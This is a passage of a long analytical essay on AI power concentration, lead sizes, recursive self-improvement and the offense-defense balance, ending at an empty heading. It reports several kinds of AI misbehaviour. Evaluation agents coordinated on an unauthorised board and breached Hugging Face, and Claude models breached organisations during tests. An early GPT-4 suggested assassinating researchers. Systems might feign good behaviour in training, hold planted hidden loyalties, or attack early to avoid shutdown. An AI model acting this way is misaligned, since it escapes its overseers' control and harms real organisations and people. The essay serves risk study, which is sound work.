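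States have had to take some account of what their citizens want because they rely on them for taxes, administration and defence. Governments that live on oil revenue, which political scientists call rentier states, depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Taxes on AI profits could put every government in that position. AI could also replace police officers and soldiers who might refuse an order, help governments stop protests before they grow, and draft laws that citizens cannot understand without AI. Elections might continue but have less and less influence on what governments do.

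These institutions might fail to correct one another even if every AI system obeyed its instructions. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them, and the companies could use their wealth to influence both the government and public opinion.

### Would aligned advisers prevent it?

Aligned AI systems could warn people. A voter, shareholder or minister could ask an honest and very capable AI adviser whether present policies will leave people powerless, and it would tell them if so. People would still hold the votes and the shares, so they could change course. One critic of the gradual disempowerment argument adds that the people in charge of organisations will want honest systems out of self-interest, and that courts can deal with the few organisations that misbehave.

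Supporters of the argument answer that people who know about a danger may still be unable to stop it. Governments have known about the scientific consensus on climate change for decades and still have not done enough. An adviser might tell a citizen that only a massive reform of government would help, but refuse to explain how to force one because doing so would be illegal. Advisers may also not become this capable until AI can already replace most people, and some people may have much better advisers than others.

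The objection succeeds against the scenario in which people gradually lose power without noticing. It is weaker against Critch's scenario, in which boards know what they are giving up and give it up anyway. Advisers could still help the boards negotiate a common rule, but people would have to adopt it while they still had the power to enforce it.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises the possibility that people could respond to the problems as they emerge. Its rough guess is that gradual disempowerment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. It also argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, because humans are often selfish and incompetent. That is a fair point about individual decisions, but a society that can never take back control has lost something even if its AI systems govern well.

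Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a catastrophe. A commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* calls gradual disempowerment a real problem but not an existential one by itself. By that standard, humanity's potential would technically be fulfilled even if one billionaire took over the Earth and killed nearly everyone who did not share his ideology, as long as his AI systems still obeyed him. Anyone who wants humanity as a whole to keep control over its affairs would not consider this outcome safe.

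In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit complains that critics tend to move the hard part of the problem to whichever institution they are not discussing. For example, someone who relies on the state to redistribute wealth should also explain what will keep the state answerable to people who no longer fund it. The complaint is justified when critics mention only one remedy, but it does not prove that every combination of remedies would fail.

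Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the opposite criticism of Kulveit and colleagues. He says they describe feedback that worsens the loss of influence but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as organised resistance by people who are losing jobs and power. People also act on what they expect. If customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money, which can ruin a healthy bank. Jedlička therefore thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could cause major upheaval before such AI arrives, which he calls a social singularity.

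If his criticism is right, a smooth slide into powerlessness is less likely, but the outcome is not necessarily safer. Resistance might produce good laws while people can still strike and vote effectively, or it might frighten a government into automating its police.

### Seizing power with obedient AI

Power could concentrate much faster than this. *AI enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. Anyone who wants to overthrow a government, or to rule without one, has always needed soldiers, police officers and officials, who can refuse to take part. Obedient AI could do their work without refusing, and better alignment would make it more reliable for the people seizing power.

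Methods that make AI do what its designers intend could be used to make it obey the constitution or a dictator. A head of government might replace the armed forces with systems that obey him personally. The head of an AI company might keep the most capable systems for his own use and plan with their help. Someone involved in training might give the systems a hidden loyalty, so that they appear to serve the state until they receive a particular order.

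A commenter on *AI enabled coups* argues that anyone attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power, because the plotters would have to trust AI to act for them and could not easily use people to keep it in check. Preparations for a human coup can therefore increase the danger of an AI takeover. If the systems did hand power back to the person who gave the order, their alignment would have worked as that person intended, but the outcome would still be bad for everyone else.

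Other people may want to do harm without ruling anyone. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) points out that alignment can reduce misuse by customers. If a developer does not want its system to help anyone build a biological weapon, an aligned system will refuse. Training a system only to be helpful has the opposite effect. OpenAI first trained an early version of GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible. When a tester posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, the model suggested assassinating leading AI researchers and named some. OpenAI trained the model to be less harmful before releasing it.

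Such refusals are reliable only while the developer controls the model. By 2023, someone with a copy of a language model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) could largely remove its safeguards with an ordinary computer and a few hundred dollars.

In his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, David Krueger, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that systems aligned with their developers would concentrate power to an extreme degree, while systems aligned with their users might bring something like anarchy. If everyone woke up tomorrow a thousand times smarter, he suggests, many people would probably start to exploit flaws in laws and customs that nobody is clever enough to exploit now. He adds that people may be able to adapt their rules in time if the change is smooth enough. Developers can reduce both risks by building systems that serve users within limits, but somebody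 has to set those limits and decide who may change them.

### When alignment work backfires

Guest and colleagues strongly support alignment research, but they describe four ways it could increase the risk of large-scale accidents or misuse. One is capability spillover, which raises the risk if the research advances dangerous abilities more than it improves safeguards.

Another is the "bad principal problem", in which the principal, the person or organisation that a system obeys, wants to do harm. Better alignment then makes the system more useful for that purpose and less likely to cause an accident that hurts the principal. For example, a totalitarian government might hesitate to use unreliable AI for mass surveillance, but go ahead once researchers have made it reliable. Guest and colleagues propose denying malicious actors access to large computing clusters and to the weights of the most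 powerful models. This is difficult when the actor is a government with its own data centres.

Alignment work can also create a false sense of security. In one experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the people judging it. A more capable system might behave well during training so that its developer would deploy it. Even a method that works on present systems may fail on stronger ones, after its early success has persuaded the public that regulation is unnecessary. Companies can add to the confusion by doing safety work mainly to improve their reputations.

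Guest and colleagues suggest that Microsoft may have helped the world by not making its Sydney chatbot better behaved before release. Microsoft could probably have done so with existing training methods, though these might not work on more capable systems. The public failure made more people aware of alignment problems and did little harm. This is a reason to publish failures and to say which methods may stop working, but a weak reason to leave faults in place, because the next public failure may do more harm. Guest and colleagues also want outside auditors to examine risky systems. They recommend that developers let people use these systems without releasing the weights, so that developers can still restrict or withdraw any system that turns out to be dangerous.

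The last problem is the "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for everyone else. Suppose a company would earn $1 billion from releasing a system and lose $10 billion if it caused a catastrophe. The company gains from the release if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%. If society would gain $10 billion from the release but lose $10 trillion in a catastrophe, the release is worthwhile for society only if the chance is below 0.1%. At a 20% risk, the company would keep the system off the market. If alignment work lowers the risk to 5%, the company would release it, raising the actual chance of catastrophe from zero to 5%. More alignment work could bring the risk below 0.1%, but the company has little reason of its own to wait for it.

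Krueger calls the same problem the "ditch of danger". Guest and colleagues thank him for improving their understanding of it, so the two accounts are not independent. Krueger's example is a system that would earn its owner a billion dollars but has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With about eight billion people alive, the expected death toll is 8,000. He thinks that if such systems exist, everyone will probably die very quickly. At that level of risk, however, extinction would become more likely than not only after almost 700,000 independent releases. His conclusion therefore holds only if there are a vast number of such systems or each one is much riskier than in his example.

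The 2026 attack on Hugging Face resembles the dangerous valley. OpenAI's agents were dependable enough for the company to use them, but they strayed from their task. The case shows that developers do run such systems, but not that alignment research caused the problem, because OpenAI might have used the agents even if they had been less dependable.

Guest and colleagues propose requiring developers to have a licence to build or deploy risky systems, since a government has more reason than a company to consider the harm to others. They would also limit how many actors can deploy such systems, by restricting access to large computing clusters and protecting model weights from theft. They acknowledge that restricting access to computing might concentrate power.

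### What a decisive advantage changes

A decisive advantage is the extreme form of this last remedy. If one actor controls all powerful AI, no rival can rush a partly reliable system into use, and the leader can wait until its own system is safer. It can also keep people involved in decisions without being overtaken, so Critch's boards could keep meeting. Under competition, Krueger expects human involvement to become a huge disadvantage, because an organisation may take weeks to discuss results that an AI system could act on within milliseconds.

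If one leader dominates, its own faults matter far more. Suppose one in ten possible leaders would abuse absolute power. A single dominant leader then brings a 10% chance of lasting tyranny. With ten equally powerful leaders, the chance that at least one would abuse such power rises to 65%, but the others may be able to stop him. A small group that seized the dominant organisation would control everything, whereas the same coup in a world of many actors would capture only one of them. Mistakenly believing that the leader's AI systems are safe also becomes more dangerous, because no other developer's systems would be left to contain them if they had a hidden flaw.

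A decisive advantage has mixed effects on gradual disempowerment. Without rivals, the leader has less reason to replace officials and soldiers with faster machines. But if it does so anyway, perhaps to save money or avoid dissent, its citizens lose their influence just as they would under competition, and have no other power to turn to.

A coalition might avoid some of these dangers by requiring several independent institutions to approve any major use of its most powerful systems. Such checks take time, so the coalition can keep them only while its lead is secure. If a rival is a few months behind, the coalition's members will be under pressure to remove the checks when they already control most of the world's AI power.

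## How large a lead can anyone gain and keep?

Every position described so far depends on how far one developer or country can get ahead of the rest. If leads stay small, nobody can gain a decisive advantage. This prevents a careful laboratory from stopping its rivals, but also prevents a would-be dictator or a single misaligned system from overpowering everyone else. If leads become very large, the first actor to pull ahead may decide the outcome for everyone, and safety then depends on that actor's intentions and on whether it has aligned its system.

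### From months to ability

People usually measure leads in months, but a month's lead is a larger advantage when progress is faster. If ability doubles every *d* months, a developer *m* months ahead of a rival on the same path is 2^(*m*/*d*) times as capable.

| Ability doubles every | Seven-week lead | Three-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
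| Four months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| Month | 3 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| Fortnight | 11 times | about 90 times | about 8,000 times |

A three-month lead gives a developer a system about 1.7 times as capable as its rival's if ability doubles every four months, and a vastly more capable one if ability doubles every fortnight. At the faster rate, the rival would have to stay within about ten days of the leader to keep the gap at 1.7 times. This calculation treats ability as a single quantity, though, and nobody knows how large a multiple would be enough to win a war or take over a government.

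### A winner in a gradual takeoff

Christiano has expected since his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that weaker AI will transform the world before overwhelmingly powerful AI arrives. He argued that AI slightly worse than the best would give its owners almost as much economic growth and military strength. On this view, the leader would face rivals who are nearly its equals.

Christiano also thinks that a developer can't get far ahead by keeping its inventions to itself. It needs chips, energy and money from the rest of the economy, and competitors that sell their inventions can get more of all three. But a company can sell the use of its system without revealing how it works, much as Google sells access to its search engine. A government can also tax the whole economy and spend the money on a secret project, which then doesn't have to sell anything.

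Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, argued in 2019 that even a gradual takeoff could give one group a decisive advantage. He accepted Christiano's picture of takeoff as an Industrial Revolution running ten to a hundred times faster. He claimed that since the original Industrial Revolution, a country thirty years ahead of the rest could have conquered the world, because new kinds of ships and aircraft quickly made whole fleets obsolete. If progress were ten to a hundred times faster, a lead of about four months to three years should be enough. Technology companies often have such leads, and a single company might keep its discoveries secret for a few years more easily than an industrial economy could for decades.

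In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo withdrew a central step in his argument because he had confused a lead in discoveries with a lead in time. A developer with 100 discoveries that its rival lacks is one year ahead if the rival makes 100 a year. If progress everywhere becomes ten times faster, the same 100 discoveries give a lead of only about five weeks, and the leader needs 1,000 to stay a year ahead.

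He compares two such projects to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. If both projects keep all their discoveries secret, the distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the gap in time shrinks greatly.

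One commenter asked whether world domination would depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo agreed that it might, which would make his correction less damaging. But if it depends on the proportional lead in ideas, shared progress still erodes that lead, because 100 hoarded ideas matter less when everyone has 10,000 than when everyone has 1,000.

Kokotajlo still thinks that one company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He imagines the company, already controlled by its own AI systems, taking over the government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery" rather than fighting the United States. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated, so their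 remaining disagreement is mostly about companies.

### Leads among released models

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of more than 50 tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the top place in turn and held it for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 held it longest, for 98 days.

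These figures count models, so they include changes in which a company's new model overtook its own older one. By the scores and release dates in Epoch's table, OpenAI held first place from August 2025 to the end of June 2026, except for about three weeks when Google's Gemini 3 Pro led. But its margins were small. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 in April 2026, and less than seven weeks later Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0. Each score is uncertain by several points, so some of the 17 changes may not be real. The index is better evidence for Christiano's picture of close competition than for who was ahead.

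In May 2026, Epoch AI also compared the best closed models with the best open-weight ones. The open models had lagged by an average of four months since January, compared with three months from January 2023 to October 2025. The four-month lag is the time until the closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months. The six-month figure is probably closer to the truth, because the average gap was eight points, or about six or seven months of progress at the pace from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro. Even six months may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests that their developers cannot prepare for.

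The lag between countries looks similar. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, scored about the same as Gemini 3 Pro had six months earlier. If ability doubles every four months, a six-month lag means the leader has 2.8 times the follower's ability.

The four-month assumption is based on the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people, and finds the length at which a system succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, while *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) put it at roughly four months. A system that handles tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as useful or dangerous. METR (May 2026) considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The best systems had reached that limit,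 so METR's figures cannot show whether progress has since become much faster.

### Can AI research accelerate itself?

The lower rows of the table become realistic if AI systems take over the work of improving AI. Anthropic reported in September 2026, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. But a system can lead a large share of the work without making the company progress much faster, for instance if every project still has to wait for the same computers.

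Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating without any more researchers or computing power. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help to find better algorithms. But as researchers use up the easy discoveries, the next ones take more effort. The acceleration sustains itself if

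(return to research) × (gain in research effort from more capable AI) × (gain in capability from better algorithms) > 1.

They estimate the first number at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the resources devoted to research have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the third at about 6.5, with capability measured in ECI points. The second must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point would have to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

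Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain is about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is a factor of 4^(1/16), or about 9%, per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and if so, the true average is even further below the threshold.

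However, the return may have risen recently, which an average would not show. If the gain from twofold to fourfold came entirely in the last four points, each of those points added 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also think the return is rising, citing OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. The calculation is therefore evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration up to mid-2026, but it does little to rule one out in 2027.

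The threshold separates three ways a lead can develop. Suppose two laboratories follow the same path three months apart. If growth slows over time, the second gradually approaches the first in ability. If growth continues at a steady rate, the leader stays the same multiple ahead. If growth keeps accelerating, the multiple keeps increasing even though the follower stays three months behind, as with Kokotajlo's cars.

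An acceleration could also be brief. AI may quickly improve the parts of training that are easy to measure and leave other parts unchanged. If software already runs at half its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its speed. Experiments also need computing power, and by one estimate they used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. Progress might also be narrow. AI could become much better at improving algorithms but only slightly better at running a factory or planning a war. A laboratory could then be far ahead on tests without having a decisive advantage.

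### Chips, factories and weapons

A lead in model quality is easier to lose than a lead in computing power. A rival that steals a model or discovers the same method can copy the result in days, but it still needs chips to run it. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, so having ten times as many chips as a rival is equal to nearly two years of that growth. China may be half a year behind the United States in released models and, as Amodei argues, several years behind in producing advanced chips.

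Computing power can partly make up for a weaker model, because more chips can run more copies of it. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues use imply that one ECI point is worth 16% to 35% more copies doing research, so the eight-point gap between closed and open models is worth 3.3 to 11 times as many copies. These estimates are old and combine different studies, and many weak researchers cannot always replace a strong one. Still, a developer with a slightly worse model and far more chips might be ahead.

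A rival that steals the leader's methods gains less from them if it has few chips. Cunningham and colleagues accept evidence that better algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones. The same effect limits a runaway leader, whose improved algorithms may eventually need more computing power than it has.

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, examines how a lead in AI might become a lead in everything else without a war. It assumes that AI and robots will eventually do mental and physical work. An economy could then use its output to build more of them, which would produce more output, so its growth rate would rise as it got larger. Most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth this much.

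In Forethought's simplest model, an economy of initial size *Y*₀ grows to *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*) after time *t*, where *k* sets the speed. Under this formula, output becomes infinite at a finite date. If one country starts twice as large as another and they don't trade or share technology, it is three times as large halfway to the date when its own output becomes infinite, and 11 times as large nine tenths of the way there. No real economy can have infinite output, but the model shows how a modest lead could become overwhelming if growth kept accelerating for long enough.

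Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. A country or group of countries needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest on its own. Forethought thinks the United States might reach this level, because Britain's share of the world economy grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar change would give the United States about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

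However, no country makes everything it needs. If America stopped trading with the companies that supply its chipmaking machines, it would have to learn to make the machines itself. Forethought suggests that total output might temporarily fall to a third of its previous level, but that a government could accept this if growth were fast enough to recover the loss within weeks or months. It could also end the trade gradually.

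Forethought finds it harder to answer the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. They can train models on the answers of American systems, take apart American robots and hire spies. American companies would also have good reason to help them, because most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States. For example, American AI systems might direct German workers to build advanced robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block profitable sales, which would make Americans poorer in the short run.

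Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. It thinks such an effort would most likely come from an alliance against authoritarian states, though a small group that seized power might also try. It thinks a single company is less likely than a country to outgrow the rest of the world, but still finds it "strikingly plausible".

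This gives some reason to think a coalition could keep a lead, and less reason to think a laboratory could. A coalition that already has most of the world's wealth and chip production could become dominant without an abrupt jump in AI. But its members would have to give up trade with outsiders and trust that the other members won't later exclude them too.

### Secrecy, theft and unreleased models

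Epoch's rankings date a model from its release, but developers use models before then. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that selected partners used it to find and fix faults before its public release. In June, 21 large organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record. The timing suggests that an unreleased system can have large effects, though it does not prove that the model caused the increase.

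Unreleased models distort the comparison only if some developers hold models back longer than others. If a leader appears to be seven weeks ahead and both companies keep their best models private for three months, the leader is still seven weeks ahead. If only the leader does so, its true lead is 20 weeks. With ability doubling every four months, the leader would then have about 2.2 times its rival's ability, rather than 1.3 times.

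Theft can shrink a lead, and how much depends on what the thief takes. Stolen ideas may save years of research, but the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still tested its first bomb four years after the United States did. A copy of a finished AI model is more valuable because the thief can run it immediately. To keep up after that, the thief has to match the leader's later models or steal those too.

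Automated research might make theft much harder. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that leaks and spying would fall sharply once AI systems did the research, because no people would know the important secrets and no human spy could join the team. The commenter adds that a more advanced AI would defend its owner's computers better, and thinks even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow the rest of the world if nobody attacked it or imposed a strong trade embargo.

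The reply was that AI progress might level off before the industrial expansion had finished. A country with worse AI could then catch up in software while both were still building factories. The commenter's argument also assumes that AI systems keep their owner's secrets, but a misaligned system may have reasons not to. Still, past rates of leakage may be a poor guide, because human researchers change jobs and talk to one another, which has helped keep the leading companies close together.

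### Evidence that would favour each side

Christiano's view would gain support if several companies kept matching one another within weeks as AI did more of the research. It would also gain support if independent measurements showed that each ECI point still raised research productivity by well under 15%, or if there were signs that progress was stalling for lack of computing power or data. Continued sales of the best systems to foreign companies would support it too, because they spread both the technology and the wealth it creates.

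A runaway lead would become more likely if one developer repeatedly took first place by growing margins, or if the best companies stopped selling their strongest models and used them mainly for their own research. It would also become more likely if a single company or country acquired most of the world's AI chips, or did around 30% of important research, which is Kokotajlo's figure. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit could provide some evidence of these changes by comparing internal systems with released ones.

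The same lag in months means a larger lead in capability when progress is faster. If open models remain four months behind, the best closed models are twice as capable when capability doubles every four months, but 16 times as capable when it doubles every month.

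## Can many defenders contain a few attackers?

Even an attacker with the world's best AI system has to get past everyone trying to stop it. Christiano expects aligned systems to stop attackers because they will outnumber misaligned systems and control far more of the world's resources. These advantages help less if attackers need to succeed only once, or if superior intelligence lets them win with few resources.

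### When somebody would have to strike first

In *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, Eli Tyre argues that the world would need a pre-emptive pivotal act only if two conditions hold. Powerful AI systems in conflict would have to end up using a means of attack that favours either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and somebody would have to be able to develop and deploy it cheaply or quietly. Otherwise, Tyre thinks, many roughly aligned systems could defeat even the world's most powerful system, provided that it is only slightly ahead of the next best and that the systems do not collude.

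Tyre expects attackers to find such a means because they choose where to fight. People might be safe from cyberattacks, drones and propaganda and still die in an engineered pandemic. One reader objected that weapons that strongly favour attackers are rare. Russia could choose among many ways of attacking Ukraine but failed to conquer it, and German submarines did great damage to Allied shipping in the First World War without winning the war. Tyre replied that aggressors usually want to take over a country rather than annihilate it, and that Russia has enough nuclear weapons to destroy Ukraine. This reply works for an attacker that needs nothing from its victims. An AI system that still depends on people to run power stations and make chips has fewer weapons to choose from, at least until machines can replace those people.

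To illustrate an advantage in intelligence, Tyre imagines two AI systems commanding fleets of drones and asks how many extra drones the less intelligent one needs to match the other. Suppose the defenders have 99 drones for every one of the attacker's. If doubling a system's ability is worth ten times as many drones, the attacker needs about four times the defenders' ability to match them. If doubling it is worth only twice as many drones, the attacker needs 99 times their ability. With ability doubling every four months, the attacker would need a lead of eight months in the first case and more than two years in the second. Nobody knows the real exchange rate between ability and numbers, and it probably differs between kinds of conflict. An attacker could also start where intelligence helps most, perhaps on the stock market, and use the money it makes there in other kinds of conflict.

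Cost and secrecy determine whether governments can enforce a ban. Nuclear weapons strongly favour the attacker, but only about nine states have them, since uranium is scarce and the weapons are hard to develop. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that controlling them still took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Tyre thinks that if anyone could make an equally destructive weapon at home, the only remedy would be to stop people from developing the AI that would invent it. He leaves open whether one actor, a state or a coalition of states should do this, so his argument does not by itself require a single winner.

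New technology can also overturn a balance that favours defenders. Tyre notes that mounted knights displaced the phalanx, and that longbows and firearms later made the knights vulnerable. Defenders have often recovered, as when convoys protected merchant ships from submarines. Tabarrok argues in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* that the balance has stayed fairly stable through past technological change. Part of the evidence is that deaths in conflict show no long-run trend. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* objects that such deaths do not measure the balance, because a weapon that made attack much easier might deter everyone from fighting and so reduce deaths. Past stability is also weak evidence about a period in which, as Tyre fears, AI might produce new weapons every few months.

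### The odds of stopping every attack

If 100 hostile systems each have an independent 1% chance of breaking through all defences, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. Defenders can lower this figure by improving their defences or reducing the number of hostile systems. They can also limit the harm from a breach by making the world better able to recover.

| Situation | Hostile systems | Chance that each breaks through | Chance that a breach is beyond recovery | Chance of catastrophe |
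|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 1% | 100% | 63% |
| Better defence | 100 | 0.1% | 100% | 10% |
| Fewer hostile systems | 10 | 1% | 100% | 10% |
| Better recovery | 100 | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| All three halved | 50 | 0.5% | 50% | 12% |
| All three cut to a tenth | 10 | 0.1% | 10% | 0.1% |

A tenfold improvement in any one of the three factors helps about equally. Halving all three helps nearly as much and may be much easier.

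These are the odds for a single round of attacks. If the same systems try again every year, a 10% annual risk adds up to about 65% over ten years, so defences have to keep improving. If defenders can halve the annual risk each year, the total risk stays below 19% however long the attacks continue.

The systems may not fail independently either. If all 100 use the same method, they succeed or fail together. The chance of any breach is then only 1%, but a breach would involve all 100 systems at once, and recovery would be much harder.

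In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Barten and Martin (2025) expect that some misaligned systems would attack early, despite poor odds, because their developers might otherwise shut them down or replace them. This would increase the number of attacks but also warn people about the danger.

Barten and Martin recommend defence in depth against such attacks, but warn that it fails if an attacker can win in a single domain and that win is enough for a takeover. If the chance of a fatal attack is 20% in biology and 1% each in cyberattack, physical force and persuasion, the total is about 22%. Eliminating the three small risks only lowers the total to 20%, while halving the biological risk lowers it to about 13%.

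### What changes when both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, model ground invasion and the search for software flaws. In both models, as attackers and defenders invest more, the attacker gains an advantage at first and the defender gains one later.

Take a program with *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds and repairs *D*, each at random. The attacker can then expect to have

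*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

flaws that still work. Suppose there are ten flaws. If each side finds two, the attacker has 1.6 usable flaws on average. If each finds five, the attacker has 2.5. The number falls back to 1.6 when each finds eight and to zero when each finds all ten. At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, but once the defender has found nearly all of them, little remains for the attacker to exploit.

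Large programs make this late stage harder to reach. If a program has 1,000 flaws and both sides find 99% of them, the attacker can still use about ten. If the attacker can put in only a tenth of the defenders' effort, it can use about one. Outnumbering attackers therefore helps, but one flaw may be enough for an attack to succeed.

Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together produce this pattern. First, fully defending a point must stop an attack there. Second, defenders must eventually be able to cover every point. Third, attackers must be able to exploit the gaps until then. Fourth, the attack as a whole must succeed if it succeeds at any point, and fail otherwise. Before the Normandy landings, for example, the Allies misled Germany about where they would land, so the German army had to spread its limited forces out. With far more troops on both sides, Germany could have defended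 every plausible beach more easily.

### Cyberattack

AI will probably affect cyber conflict early because both the weapons and the targets are digital. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Barten and Martin collect nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. They think attackers have a moderate advantage today, but call all their ratings speculative. Barten says AI helped with parts of the text.

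Attackers can use AI to find flaws and to run many attacks at once. Defenders can use it to find and repair the same flaws, including before they release the software, and to prove mathematically that important programs meet their specifications. A commenter on *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* cites encryption as a case where defenders gained an enormous advantage. A few centuries ago, one hired expert had a decent chance of breaking a code, but now anyone can download encryption that probably no government can break. The commenter adds that a government might still exploit a user's other mistakes.

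Disclosed vulnerabilities surged in June 2026, after selected organisations had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview. This suggests that AI can speed up defensive work. But finding a flaw doesn't protect affected computers until their owners install the fix, which may take hospitals or power companies months.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested AI systems on simulated networks. An early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra successfully attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, September 2026). These tests ran without OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse. The increase is a good reason for concern, but 29.2% is not the chance that Astra would breach a real, well-defended network.

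OpenAI's agents breached a real company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026) and later press coverage, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. METR (August 2026) reported that the agents had been taking part in a cyber evaluation and were supposed to be isolated from one another. But about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

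People did not contain the agents until a week after the attack had ended, so the case is better evidence for recovery than for prevention. OpenAI also controlled the agents and could restrict them once it knew what they had done. A system that was trying to escape might have used that week to copy itself onto other computers. More than half of the agents cooperated in the attack, which is also a bad sign for plans that rely on many AI systems to police one another.

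Hugging Face was one of several victims. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed breaches during badly configured evaluations dating back to April. These incidents show that some AI systems can leave a test and damage real targets before anyone stops them, but not that an AI system can take over the world's networks.

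### Biological weapons

Barten and Martin think biology strongly favours attackers. The basic reason, given in PauseAI's *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety*, is that a virus copies itself, while people have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine. If infections double every three days, one case becomes about a thousand in a month and a million in two. Defenders who detect the outbreak fifteen days earlier face about a thirtieth as many cases.

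AI could help attackers design or produce pathogens, and help defenders detect outbreaks and develop treatments. Defenders can also stock protective equipment, monitor for disease, and screen orders for synthetic DNA without knowing which pathogen to expect. Vaccines that spread from person to person might keep up with a virus, but Barten and Martin doubt whether they would be legal or acceptable to the public. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* quotes Amodei, who also sees an asymmetry between attack and defence in biology but thinks future technology could conceivably shift the balance towards defence.

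The best experiment on whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology, a randomised trial published in 2026, found no significant difference on its primary measure. This is mildly reassuring about the models it tested, but they dated from mid-2025, and nobody has published a comparable trial of 2026 models.

A null result can also hide a real effect when few people succeed. Suppose 5% of novices can complete a difficult task without AI and 10% can with it. In a trial with 80 people in each group, about four would succeed without AI and eight with it. Chance alone often produces a difference that small, so the trial could return a null result even though AI doubled the success rate.

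A trial of novices also cannot show how much AI helps trained scientists. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The need for a laboratory, materials and practical skill remains an obstacle, but a smaller one for a government or a well-funded group than for a lone beginner.

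### Physical force

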